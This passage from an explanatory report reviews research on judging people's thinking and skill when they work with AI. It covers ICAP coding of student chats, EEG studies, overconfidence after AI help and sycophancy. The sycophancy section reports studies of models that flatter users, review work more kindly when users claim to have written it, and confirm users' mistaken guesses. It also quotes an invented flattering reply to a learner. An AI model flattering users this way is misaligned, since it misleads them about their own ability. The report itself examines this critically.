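Zhuang, Bakharia and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Task*, adapted ICAP to conversations between students and AI. They used records from 1,681 students in 40 university courses, who wrote study materials, reviewed one another's work and answered practice questions on a platform with built-in assistants. GPT-5.5 gave each conversation the highest level for which the student's own messages contained clear evidence. The table gives the shares the researchers found, with invented examples from Hana's repair of the shop program:

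| Level | What the student's messages contain | Example | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | A general request with no specific content | "Can you fix this?" | 37% |
| Active | Specific content but no reasoning | "Which orders are missing from Tuesday?" | 27% |
| Constructive | The student's own reasoning | "The gaps are too big for rounding, so maybe late orders land on the wrong day" | 14% |
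| Interactive | Reasoning that develops over several exchanges | Hana tests that idea, revises it and asks about the clock change | 13% |

The remaining 8% were off-task. These figures exclude 1,894 conversations in which students only pressed buttons that sent a ready-made message. Zhuang and colleagues count these as passive by definition, and including them would raise the passive share to about 81%.

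Two researchers agreed well on how to classify a sample of 200 conversations. GPT-5.5's classifications matched theirs somewhat less well, particularly on which conversations were active. The level also depended on the task. When students were writing their own materials, 22% of conversations were interactive, compared with 5% when they were answering practice questions. A low level may therefore reflect the task more than the student's willingness to think.

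Students rated multiple-choice questions slightly higher when other students had written them with the help of constructive or interactive AI conversations rather than passive or active ones (4.33 against 4.08 out of 5). Nobody tested what the question writers could do without the AI, so the study doesn't show whether ICAP levels predict unassisted performance.

The scale also misses thinking that people don't write in the chat. Under these coding rules, Piet, Esme and Hana's conversations about the web security exercise could all count as active, because each contained specific content but no stated reasoning. But Hana had hypotheses she didn't share, and Esme did her hardest thinking after closing the chat.

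### Brain recordings

Another possible sign is the brain's electrical activity, which an electroencephalogram (EEG) records through electrodes on the scalp. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) used EEG to study 54 people writing essays over three sessions. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. Estimated connectivity, which is roughly how strongly activity at one electrode influences activity at another, was strongest in people without tools and weakest in people using ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also struggled to quote from essays they had just written.

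Only 18 people completed a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users had weaker brain connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as a sign of lower engagement. They conclude that relying on ChatGPT may have lasting negative effects on thinking.

The study attracted wide attention and much criticism. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that scientists warned against reading too much into such a small experiment. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also point out that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without making clear how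 they had corrected for running so many. With that many tests, some differences will appear by chance.

In the fourth session, people wrote about topics they had already covered, so practice could also have affected their essays and brain activity. Stanković and colleagues recommend adding a comparison group that returns to a familiar topic with the same tool as before. They also doubt that quoting a sentence is a good test of understanding. People who had used a search engine did as well at quoting as people who had used no tools, which does not fit the idea that more outside help always does more harm.

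Even a large, careful study would have to establish what weaker connectivity means. Stanković and colleagues argue that it could reflect a change of strategy, a shift of attention or lower motivation. By the third session, connectivity had also fallen among the people using ChatGPT, and Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that their brains were handling a familiar task more efficiently. If weaker connectivity can mean either less thinking or more efficient thinking, an employer can't tell from it which one occurred.

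The fourth session did include unassisted work, but it offers little support for connectivity as a predictor. The former ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity than people who had written without tools all along, yet teachers and an AI judge gave their essays high scores.

### Ranking the measures

Li and colleagues recorded several of these measures for the same Othello players. The number of messages a player sent had almost no link with later unassisted play (+0.08). Average message length had a stronger link (+0.25), but that link largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for thinking aloud. Thinking aloud still predicted later play after they accounted for message length. The reasoning in the messages apparently mattered, not how much people wrote.

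Self-reported effort was a weaker sign. Players who later did better alone had reported slightly more effort during the assisted puzzle (4.9 against 4.3 out of 7), but the researchers made fourteen comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, so this difference could easily be chance. The same players had rated their own success with the assistant lower (2.7 against 3.7), so feeling more successful was associated with doing worse alone later.

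Judged by how well they predict later unassisted performance, the measures rank roughly as follows:

| Rank | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning in messages | Predicted later play in two games, more strongly in Othello |
| 2 | Time on task | Fell along with supervised test results, but only in comparisons of large groups |
| 3 | Self-reported effort | One small difference that may be chance |
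| 4 | ICAP level, edits and reliance scores | Plausible, but not yet tested against later unassisted work |
| 5 | Brain connectivity | No demonstrated link, and an unclear meaning |

ICAP could soon rank higher if someone tested it, because its constructive level is close to what Li and colleagues call thinking aloud. Whether time should rank above self-reported effort is debatable, and neither is much use for judging one person.

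Even the best measure is weak for that purpose. A correlation of 0.36 means thinking aloud accounts for only about 13% of the variation in how the Othello players ranked. The measure would probably become less useful if recruiters relied on it, since applicants could type out reasoning for show or have an AI write it. An employer will learn more from watching Hana solve a comparable exercise without AI than from any of these measures. Her messages are more useful when such a test is impractical, or when a teacher wants to notice during the work that someone has stopped thinking and is only typing "now?".

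## How accurately users judge their own ability after AI help

Nobody tests Hana without AI on an ordinary working day, so she has to judge for herself what she could handle alone. If she overrates her ability, she may accept a job she can't do on an isolated network, or skip practice she needs.

People who have worked with an AI can make three different judgements about the result. Suppose Piet attempts ten security exercises with his assistant and then describes how it went:

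| What he judges | Piet's answer | What would show whether he is right |
|---|---|---|
| The joint result | "We solved eight" | The number of correct flags |
| His own share | "About half of the thinking was mine" | A record of the work |
| His unaided ability | "I could have solved five alone" | His score on comparable exercises without AI |

Piet could be wrong about one of these and right about the others. For example, he may count the flags correctly and still wrongly think he would have found most of them himself. Only his answer about working alone concerns his own skill.

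### The joint result

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of how accurately people judge their own scores when they use AI. In Study 1, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, appeared beside each question, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. At the end, they estimated that they had got an average of 16.5 questions right using the AI, but their average score was 13.0.

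ChatGPT probably improved their scores, since 3,543 people who took the same test without help in an earlier study averaged 9.5. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the people using it. By the researchers' count, 59% of participants described relying heavily on the AI, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

Study 2 tested whether people would judge more accurately if they had a reason to try. Fernandes and colleagues promised extra money to participants whose estimates came close to their scores. They also included a group without AI:

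| Group | People | Average estimate | Average score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 16.5 | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

AI users still overestimated their scores when promised money, but people without AI overestimated theirs by about as much. The studies are therefore good evidence that people who use AI overestimate how well they and the AI did together, but not that AI causes the error. Study 1 seemed to show a larger bias with AI, but it compared its participants with people other researchers had tested earlier. Study 2 made a fairer comparison and found no clear difference.

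Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In Study 1 they averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, so they had only a faint sense of which answers were wrong. In Study 2, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong answer by the same person about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without it. Ratings unrelated to correctness would give 50%. AI users were poor at spotting their mistakes, but no worse than people working alone.

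Fernandes and colleagues found that people who reported a better technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies). Because this understanding was self-reported, the correlation could arise simply because people who overrate their test scores also overrate their knowledge of AI.

### The Dunning-Kruger pattern

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did badly on a test tended to overestimate their performance most, while those who did well tended to underestimate it. They explained this by saying that recognising a good answer takes much the same skill as producing one. Critics think part of the pattern is a statistical artefact. For example, someone who guesses unluckily ends up among the low scorers, so a reasonable estimate of their usual performance looks too high.

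Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model to test whether the pattern survives when people use AI. In simplified form, it has two equations:

actual score = 20 × Φ(θ)

estimated score = 20 × Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is the person's skill at the task with whatever help they have, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The bias b raises everyone's estimate. The noise σ measures how poorly people judge their own level. If σ is 1, then apart from the bias, people know where they stand. If σ is larger, estimates bunch towards the middle, so weak performers guess too high and strong ones too low.

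In Study 1 the model put b at 0.23 and σ at 1.78 for people without AI, and b at 0.45 and σ at 1.01 for people with it. Putting those values into the equations gives these estimates for a weak and a strong performer:

| Actual score | Estimate without AI | Estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| 16.8 | 15.1 | 18.5 |

Without AI, the weak performer guesses 2.6 points too high and the strong one 1.7 too low, which is the classic Dunning-Kruger pattern. With AI, this pattern disappears because strong performers also guess too high, while weak performers become no more accurate. Study 2 also found less noise in self-assessments with AI (1.13 against 1.53 without), although the bias was about the same in both groups.

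In Study 1 of *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025), the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. These raw scores don't support the paper's claim that low and high performers using AI overestimated by similar amounts. The gap is partly because someone who scores 16 out of 20 can't guess more than 4 points too high. ChatGPT also brought people's scores much closer together, which left smaller differences in performance for them to notice.

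### Who gets the credit

Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants how many questions the AI would have solved by itself. After the test, the average answer was 17.7, higher than the 16.5 they estimated for themselves and the AI together, although a few impossible answers above 20 raised the first average. On average, participants do not seem to have thought they improved on the AI's score. They seem to have overestimated the joint score largely because they overestimated how well ChatGPT would do on the test.

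People can believe an AI is excellent and still misjudge how much they used it. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* distinguishes relying too much on an AI from failing to notice its influence. A student who accepts a wrong recommendation has relied on the AI too much, but may know where the answer came from or might sincerely describe the decision as their own. The travel planners who changed their ratings after seeing a CoTrace analysis may have misjudged their share because they hadn't noticed the AI's influence.

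The way help arrives may affect how well people separate it from their own work. *Harder Than You Think* (Fisher and Oppenheimer, 2021) reports eight experiments, with 2,440 people, on when people fail to notice how much they depend on outside help. People judged themselves more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose it. If the same is true of AI, a programmer may lose track of how much help they got more easily with a tool that completes code as they type than with a chatbot they have to consult, as Piet does when he pastes in the exercise.

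### Ability without the tool

Experiments on internet search come closer to testing whether help inflates people's view of their own ability. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, had some participants look up explanations online. All participants then rated how well they could answer questions on other subjects, such as why Swiss cheese has holes. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, although their searches had not covered the answers, and the effect remained when the researchers controlled for time spent and content seen. The researchers concluded that people mistake information they can look up for knowledge in their heads.

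But the participants never had to answer the questions they had rated, so the experiments could not show that anyone had overestimated their ability, as Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*. The searchers might have been overconfident, or the other participants might have been too modest.

In an experiment published in 2021, Pieschl had 184 people answer questions in two rounds, with or without the internet in each. People with internet access gave better answers but also overestimated them more. But using the internet in the first round did not affect how people judged themselves in the second, which had unrelated questions. This is evidence against the spillover that Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported.

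Mattes and Pieschl tested 166 people, who each answered some questions with the internet and some without. Independent raters scored the answers from 0 to 7, and participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. After answering, participants' confidence exceeded their scores by 0.55 points on average with the internet and 0.25 without it. The difference is small and passes the usual threshold for statistical significance only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction.

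After participants saw the scoring rules, they judged their answers more accurately. Some apparent overconfidence may therefore come from disagreement about what counts as a good answer. Piet might say he could "do" a web exercise alone, meaning he could find the suspicious file name, while an examiner would also expect a working request.

Other researchers have replicated the original effect. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) found in four experiments that people who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Both the act of searching and the information people find seem to affect their confidence.

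Adrian Ward tested expectations of performance without the tool more directly in eight experiments published in 2021. Participants answered general knowledge questions alone or with Google, then rated their own memory and thinking. According to the British Psychological Society, some people could not tell their own knowledge from the internet's, which could make them overconfident about what they would remember later. People who had used Google also predicted that they would know more on a later test without it. Because they were predicting their unaided performance, this is some of the best evidence that outside help can inflate people's estimates of their unaided ability. The result may not extend to technical work, though, because remembering facts is a different skill from finding a flaw in a program.

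A chatbot might not have the same effect as a search engine. In two experiments, *Mind or Machine?* found that using a search engine raised people's opinion of their mental abilities, but getting online information through a digital agent did not. An agent with human features may even have lowered it. One possible reason is that an answer from something that talks like a person is harder to mistake for one's own thought. The experiments measured people's general opinion of their abilities, not how accurately they predicted a test score.

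### Predictions and ratings after AI help

Maier (2026) proposes in *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition* that people treat a result they achieved with AI as a sign of their own competence. The confidence an AI expresses could add to this effect. Koch describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the AI's expressed confidence and stayed high after the AI was gone.

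Working with ChatGPT did not seem to inflate the law-test participants' belief in their own skill. Fernandes and colleagues asked them before and after the test what they would score without AI. The average estimate was 11.64 beforehand and 11.61 afterwards, but it should have risen if participants had treated their assisted results as a clue to their own ability. Both estimates are about two points higher than other people actually scored without AI, but lower than the 13.6 that people in Study 2 estimated after taking the test alone.

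This evidence has two weaknesses. Nobody tested the AI users without ChatGPT, so their unaided scores are unknown. They also had little reason to change their minds, because they expected about 16 correct answers with AI before they started and never learned whether they did better or worse than that. Someone who sees many flags accepted might react differently.

In an experiment by Li and colleagues, players played an Othello puzzle with or without an AI assistant, and then everyone played more puzzles alone. On the first puzzle, those with the assistant finished with more discs (27.3 against 21.5 out of 64) and rated their success higher (3.1 against 2.0 out of 7). On the later puzzles, they still rated their success higher but had no reliable advantage. The earlier help may have inflated their view of their play, or the players who never had help might have rated themselves too low because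 they had done badly in the first round. Since players rated their success instead of estimating their number of discs, the experiment can't show which group was more accurate.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compares people's predicted and actual scores on a final test of six questions. All five groups, 704 people in total, underestimated their scores on average. The group that had worked without AI did so by 0.93 questions and the group that had used an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53, but the differences among the groups could easily be due to chance. People who have had AI help therefore don't always overestimate how well they did.

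### The feeling of understanding

A user might judge what they could do alone by asking whether they understood the AI's explanation. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested how far that feeling can be trusted. They randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four chatbots:

- A standard chatbot gave a full answer at once.
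- An explain-back chatbot asked users to restate each answer in their own words and corrected them.
- A contrasting chatbot presented counterarguments and common misconceptions.
- A guiding chatbot gave hints and held back the solution.

Participants used their chatbot to learn an academic concept, then rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, and a researcher marked their answers. Participants did the same with a logic puzzle about weighing coins.

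Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 but scored 1.90 out of 3 on it. Users of the explain-back chatbot rated themselves lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. As percentages of each scale's range, the standard chatbot group rated themselves at 91% and scored 63%, while the explain-back group rated themselves at 83% and scored 79%.

This comparison is rough, because a rating of 4 out of 5 does not necessarily mean someone expects 75% of the marks. The difference in marks between those two groups could also be due to chance. The coin puzzle result is firmer. Users of the guiding chatbot scored more than a standard deviation higher than users of the standard one, who averaged 1.40 out of 4.

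Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that the standard chatbot gave people confidence without competence. They may be right, but the study had no group without AI, and people may feel just as sure of themselves after reading a textbook. The three special chatbots also offered summaries and quizzes, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the explain-back design plausibly helps people judge their own ability, because those who try to put an idea into their own words quickly find out if they can't. Esme got a similar check when she closed the chat and wrote the request herself.

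### Misjudged time savings

People can also misjudge how much an AI helps them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people on short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56. In the first study, one group said they would want AI help on 33% of the tasks, but another group that could choose whether to use AI used it on 47%.

In the second study, some people predicted how long the tasks would take and others did them:

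| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People were about right in predicting how long the tasks would take without AI. They underestimated how long the tasks would take with it, largely because they overlooked the time spent writing requests and reading replies. On the easier versions of the tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone. People also overestimated the mental effort the tasks would need without AI, so if anything they underrated how easily they would manage. Because one group made the predictions and another did the tasks, the study shows the average error but can't identify which people were mistaken.

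People did not correct the error after gaining experience with AI. In the third study, people who had to use AI for two tasks later chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started by working alone. The first group was also more likely to believe that AI was faster.

Professional programmers have made a similar mistake. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI help slowed experienced software developers by 19%, contrary to expectations. AI systems have improved so much since then that the slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. The trial is still a good reason not to treat a developer's impression of being faster as proof. But someone who misjudges how much time AI saves may still judge their own programming skill accurately.

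### The missing experiment for technical work

Of the three judgements, the one about the joint result has the best evidence of overestimation. In two studies, people using ChatGPT overestimated their scores, even when they expected money for accuracy, although people without AI did much the same. There is little evidence about how people judge their own share. The search experiments give some reason to expect people to overestimate their unaided ability, but the few results on AI are mixed, and none shows that AI users overestimate a later unaided score more than other people do. The third premise of the argument about overstated skill is therefore plausible for users but unproven.

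In technical work, overestimating what one could do alone may be a bigger concern than overestimating the joint result with AI. A CTF player can hardly overestimate the joint result, because the scoreboard rejects wrong flags. Debugging gives weaker feedback, since a fix can pass today's test and fail when the clocks change. In both cases, visible success could lead people to overrate what they would achieve alone, which is the judgement researchers have tested least. Koch notes that the findings on self-assessment need replication in coding.

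A suitable experiment would randomly assign people with similar unaided scores to solve security or debugging exercises with or without an AI agent. They would then make all three judgements before attempting comparable exercises without AI.

Researchers need the comparison group to separate any effect of AI from ordinary overconfidence. Suppose the AI users predict that they will solve six exercises alone but solve only three, while the comparison group predicts five and solves four. The AI users have overestimated by three exercises and the comparison group by one, so only two of the three could be due to AI.

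The researchers should also tell only half of the participants which of their first solutions were correct. If the participants who get this feedback overrate their unaided ability more than the others do, then the law-test studies, which gave no such feedback, understate the problem for contest players. Testing both novices and professionals would show whether expertise protects people from overrating themselves, as Koch predicts.

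## What an AI assistant tells users about their skill

Contest players can also get feedback from the assistant itself. After the scoreboard accepts Hana's flag, she might ask in the same chat, "Am I good at this?" The reply could correct a mistaken opinion of her ability or create one. The assistant can draw on the whole conversation, which is more than most employers see. But its developer trained it partly on people's ratings of its replies, and people like to hear that they are good at things.

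### Flattery without false statements

Researchers call the tendency to tell people what pleases them *sycophancy*. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines it in AI systems as excessive or uncritical agreement with what a user asserts, whether about facts, judgements or feelings. An AI flatters because of its training, not to get something in return as human flatterers usually do. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

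After a security exercise, sycophancy could take several forms:

- The assistant praises its own work as if it were the user's, for example by congratulating Piet on a clever request that it wrote for him.
- It credits the user with the discovery, as in "You found a directory traversal flaw!"
- It agrees with an inflated self-description. If Piet writes that he seems to have a gift for hacking, it replies that he does.

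"You found it" is easy to defend, since Piet did submit the flag. But the wording could still affect how he sees his share of the work. Du and colleagues point out that flattery often works by exaggerating partial truths or playing down faults, without any outright falsehood. The travel planners in the CoTrace study changed their ratings of who did what after seeing an analysis of their chats. A chat that keeps crediting the user might push such ratings the other way, though the study didn't test this.

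Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) use *social sycophancy* to mean affirming users' actions, perspectives or self-image, as distinct from agreeing with a factual claim. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), the version published in Science, reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

AI models also seem to favour work that users present as their own. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini comment on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a claim that the user had written them. When another model judged one set of comments more positive, it chose the set given when the user claimed authorship 79.5% of the time, compared with about 50% if the claim made no difference. The figure was still 64.4% when the researchers told GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy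 before agreement. If Piet pastes in a script that an AI wrote and calls it his own, he will probably get a kinder review than if he doesn't say who wrote it.

Some users notice the flattery. In a study of Reddit posts, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), one person complained that ChatGPT opened its answers to technical questions with praise. ChatGPT had told this user that one question separated people who merely know React, a toolkit for building web pages, from those who really understand it. Others worried that constant praise gives people a false sense of intellectual achievement, although such concerns appeared among only about 0.26% of users in a rough keyword count.

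### What agreement does to confidence

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) recruited 557 people for a version of a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. They guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for a total of three rounds.

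The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", a chatbot told to confirm the guess might offer 8, 10, 12, and one told to contradict it might offer 2, 8, 14. Both sequences fit the true rule. The results for four of the groups were:

| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
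| Confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Run the task, with no guidance on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Show random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Random sequences made people far less confident, and about five times as many found the rule as with the ordinary chatbot. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking and make them feel intelligent. Of that group, 11.8% found the rule, but the researchers' planned comparisons of confidence did not include it.

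Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. By Bayes' theorem, a person who sees a new sequence d should revise their belief in each possible rule h as follows:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

This brings people closer to the truth if the chatbot draws d from the true rule. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws d from the user's current guess, h*, but the user still treats d as independent evidence.

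Suppose the numbers run from 2 to 20 and a participant thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. Only 8 three-number sequences fit the narrow rule, while 1,000 fit the wide one. A participant who sees 8, 10, 12 and takes it for a random example should consider the narrow rule 125 times as likely as the wide one, so their confidence in it rises from 50% to over 99%. But the chatbot chose that sequence because it fitted the guess, so it is no evidence for the guess. A random example from the true rule would almost certainly have ruled the guess out. Batista and Griffiths prove that each such user becomes more certain, but that on average they get no closer to the truth.

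An assistant could mislead Hana about her skill in the same way. If she asks whether she is good at web security and it lists only what went well, she may assume the list is a fair sample of her work. The experiment, however, measured only people's confidence in a guess about numbers during a task of about five minutes.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on chatbots and political topics with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more certain of their views and more inclined to consider themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw these chatbots as unbiased, so they had little reason to discount the agreement.

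One-sided facts made people more certain, while validation made them enjoy the conversation more. Together with the number puzzle, this suggests that selective evidence may do more than compliments to make people overconfident. The cause of the higher self-ratings is less clear. How intelligent people think they are in general is also a poor guide to the score they would predict for themselves on a security exercise.

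The study by Bo and colleagues is closer to technical work. They asked 24 students new to machine learning to debug two programs that train models, each with four planted faults. Every student used two chatbots, one that agreed with their misconceptions and one that corrected them. In exchanges involving a misconception, students relied on unhelpful advice 47% of the time with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. They also corrected fewer of their misconceptions with the agreeable chatbot and did worse on the task. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

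Bo and colleagues varied only how far the chatbot agreed with mistaken beliefs, and deliberately left out flattery. None of these studies praised people for their technical skill and then compared how skilled they thought they were with what they could do alone. It is reasonable to expect such praise to inflate people's estimates, but the size of the effect is unknown. People often misjudge their performance even without praise, so a study would need a comparison group that received none.

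### Developers' published rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a document that describes how it wants them to behave. The January 2026 version (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code might not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own abilities. Under this rule, the assistant may give Piet his flag if that is all he wants, but it should treat him differently if he has said he is learning web security.

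*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announced a new version of OpenAI's own rules, the Model Spec, organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An honest answer to Hana would therefore have to acknowledge that the assistant wrote the requests and can't be sure how skilled she is.

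Neither set of principles specifies the exact words of a reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Hana's question is one such case, because she may want information, encouragement or both.

Models also don't always follow their developers' rules. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI wanted its models to act as a sounding board instead of handing out praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model, still gave kinder comments to users who claimed a text as their own. Anthropic acknowledges in the web version of *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to the document.

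In one check for sycophancy, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic considered whether Claude's praise was in proportion to the merit of people's ideas. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. These conversations differ in kind from Hana's, so the figures don't show how often Claude overpraises technical work.

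### Three replies to Hana

Hana's transcript contains her two instructions and the requests that the assistant wrote, but not her reasons for either step. A flattering reply to "Am I good at this?" might be:

> "Absolutely! You found a directory traversal flaw and got past the server's filter. Most beginners would never think of that. You have a real talent for web security."

Hana did direct the attack, so the claim that she found the flaw is at least partly true. But the reply omits the assistant's part in it. The assistant also has no basis in the transcript for comparing her with other beginners, or for inferring a talent for the whole field from one exercise. A dismissive reply makes the opposite mistake:

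> "Not really. I wrote every request, and I could have solved this exercise without you. You only told me what to try."

Deciding what to try was an important part of the exercise, and Hana did it twice. Even if the assistant could have solved the exercise alone, that would show only that it didn't need her help. It would not show that she couldn't have managed without the assistant. The reply treats a lack of evidence about her skill as evidence that she has none. An accurate reply might be:

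> "You chose to try a file outside the public folder, and when that failed, you asked me to disguise the characters. Those two decisions led to the flag, and I hadn't suggested either. I wrote the requests. I can't tell from our chat whether you worked those steps out or remembered them from another exercise, or whether you could write the requests yourself. If you'd like to find out, you could try a similar exercise without me, and we can go through your attempt afterwards."

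Hana can check the first part of the reply by scrolling up, but she couldn't check a claim about her talent that way. The reply also separates what she did from what she might be able to do. The exercise it offers is an *unassisted probe*, a short test without AI that shows what a person can do alone.

Using the same approach, the assistant would give Piet a different answer. It could tell him that he pasted in the exercise and ran the suggested commands, and that either a novice or an expert in a hurry could have done this. Esme's chat contains only a question and an explanation, because she wrote the request after closing the chat. Unless she mentions the request, even a careful assistant will not know about the best evidence of her skill.

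### Unasked assessments and encouragement

Assessing people's skill when they haven't asked would be paternalistic. Piet may have wanted only the flag, and a note about his limited contribution at the end of every answer would be irritating and perhaps insulting. Askell and colleagues call paternalism and moralising disrespectful, and they also call flattery corrosive.

This is a good reason not to volunteer an assessment, but it doesn't justify a flattering one. If Piet asks for nothing more, the assistant can tell him that the flag is correct without adding that he found the flaw. Hana did ask, so an honest answer respects her wishes. The assistant may also have reason to speak up unasked if Piet says he will be testing a client's live system alone tomorrow. He could damage the system if he overestimates his skill, and a brief warning still leaves the decision to him.

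Encouragement is harder to dismiss, because discouraged beginners may quit before they have practised enough to become skilled. A slightly inflated opinion of their ability might do them less harm than quitting. Naveed and Fain give some support to the first part of this argument. In policy discussions, participants rated an assistant instructed to put accuracy first at an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. They lost confidence in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that most people preferred a sycophantic style when given a choice, mainly because it made them feel understood.

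However, people who received less flattering feedback did not work less. In Naveed and Fain's other study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them after feedback from an assistant. Those with the accuracy-first assistant exchanged about as many messages as the others, and their final emails were about as good. They added an average of 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for people whose assistant was gently agreeable. But these were paid participants doing two short tasks, so the study can't show whether a discouraged beginner would come back the following week.

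Naveed and Fain also note that their assistants differed in both tone and how readily they agreed, so a warmer but equally accurate assistant might have been more popular. Noshin and colleagues describe people in distress or isolation who seek affirmation for emotional support, but an assistant can be kind without overstating someone's technical skill. It could truthfully tell Hana that trying another idea after a failed request is a large part of security testing. It has less to praise in Piet's session, but it could still encourage him by suggesting that he look for the weak point himself next time before pasting anything in.

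## Whether people learn a skill while an AI helps

If Piet looked for the weak point himself before pasting anything in, he would be practising. He might also learn by reading what the assistant does, as apprentices learn by watching. We can't tell from his flags whether he is doing either, so the evidence has to come from later tests without AI. The best experiments with such a test are in programming and mathematics, and most found that people with AI learned less. Evidence from customer support suggests the opposite.

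### Learning an unfamiliar programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well 52 software developers learned Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for the programming language Python. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as running a timer while it waits for data. All of the developers used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio. The experiment had three stages:

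1. Everyone completed a short Python exercise without AI.
2. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks. One was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run. The other was to write code that fetches records and copes with missing ones. Both groups had instructions and could search the web. Half of the developers, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution on request.
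3. Everyone took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions, worth 27 points, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio.

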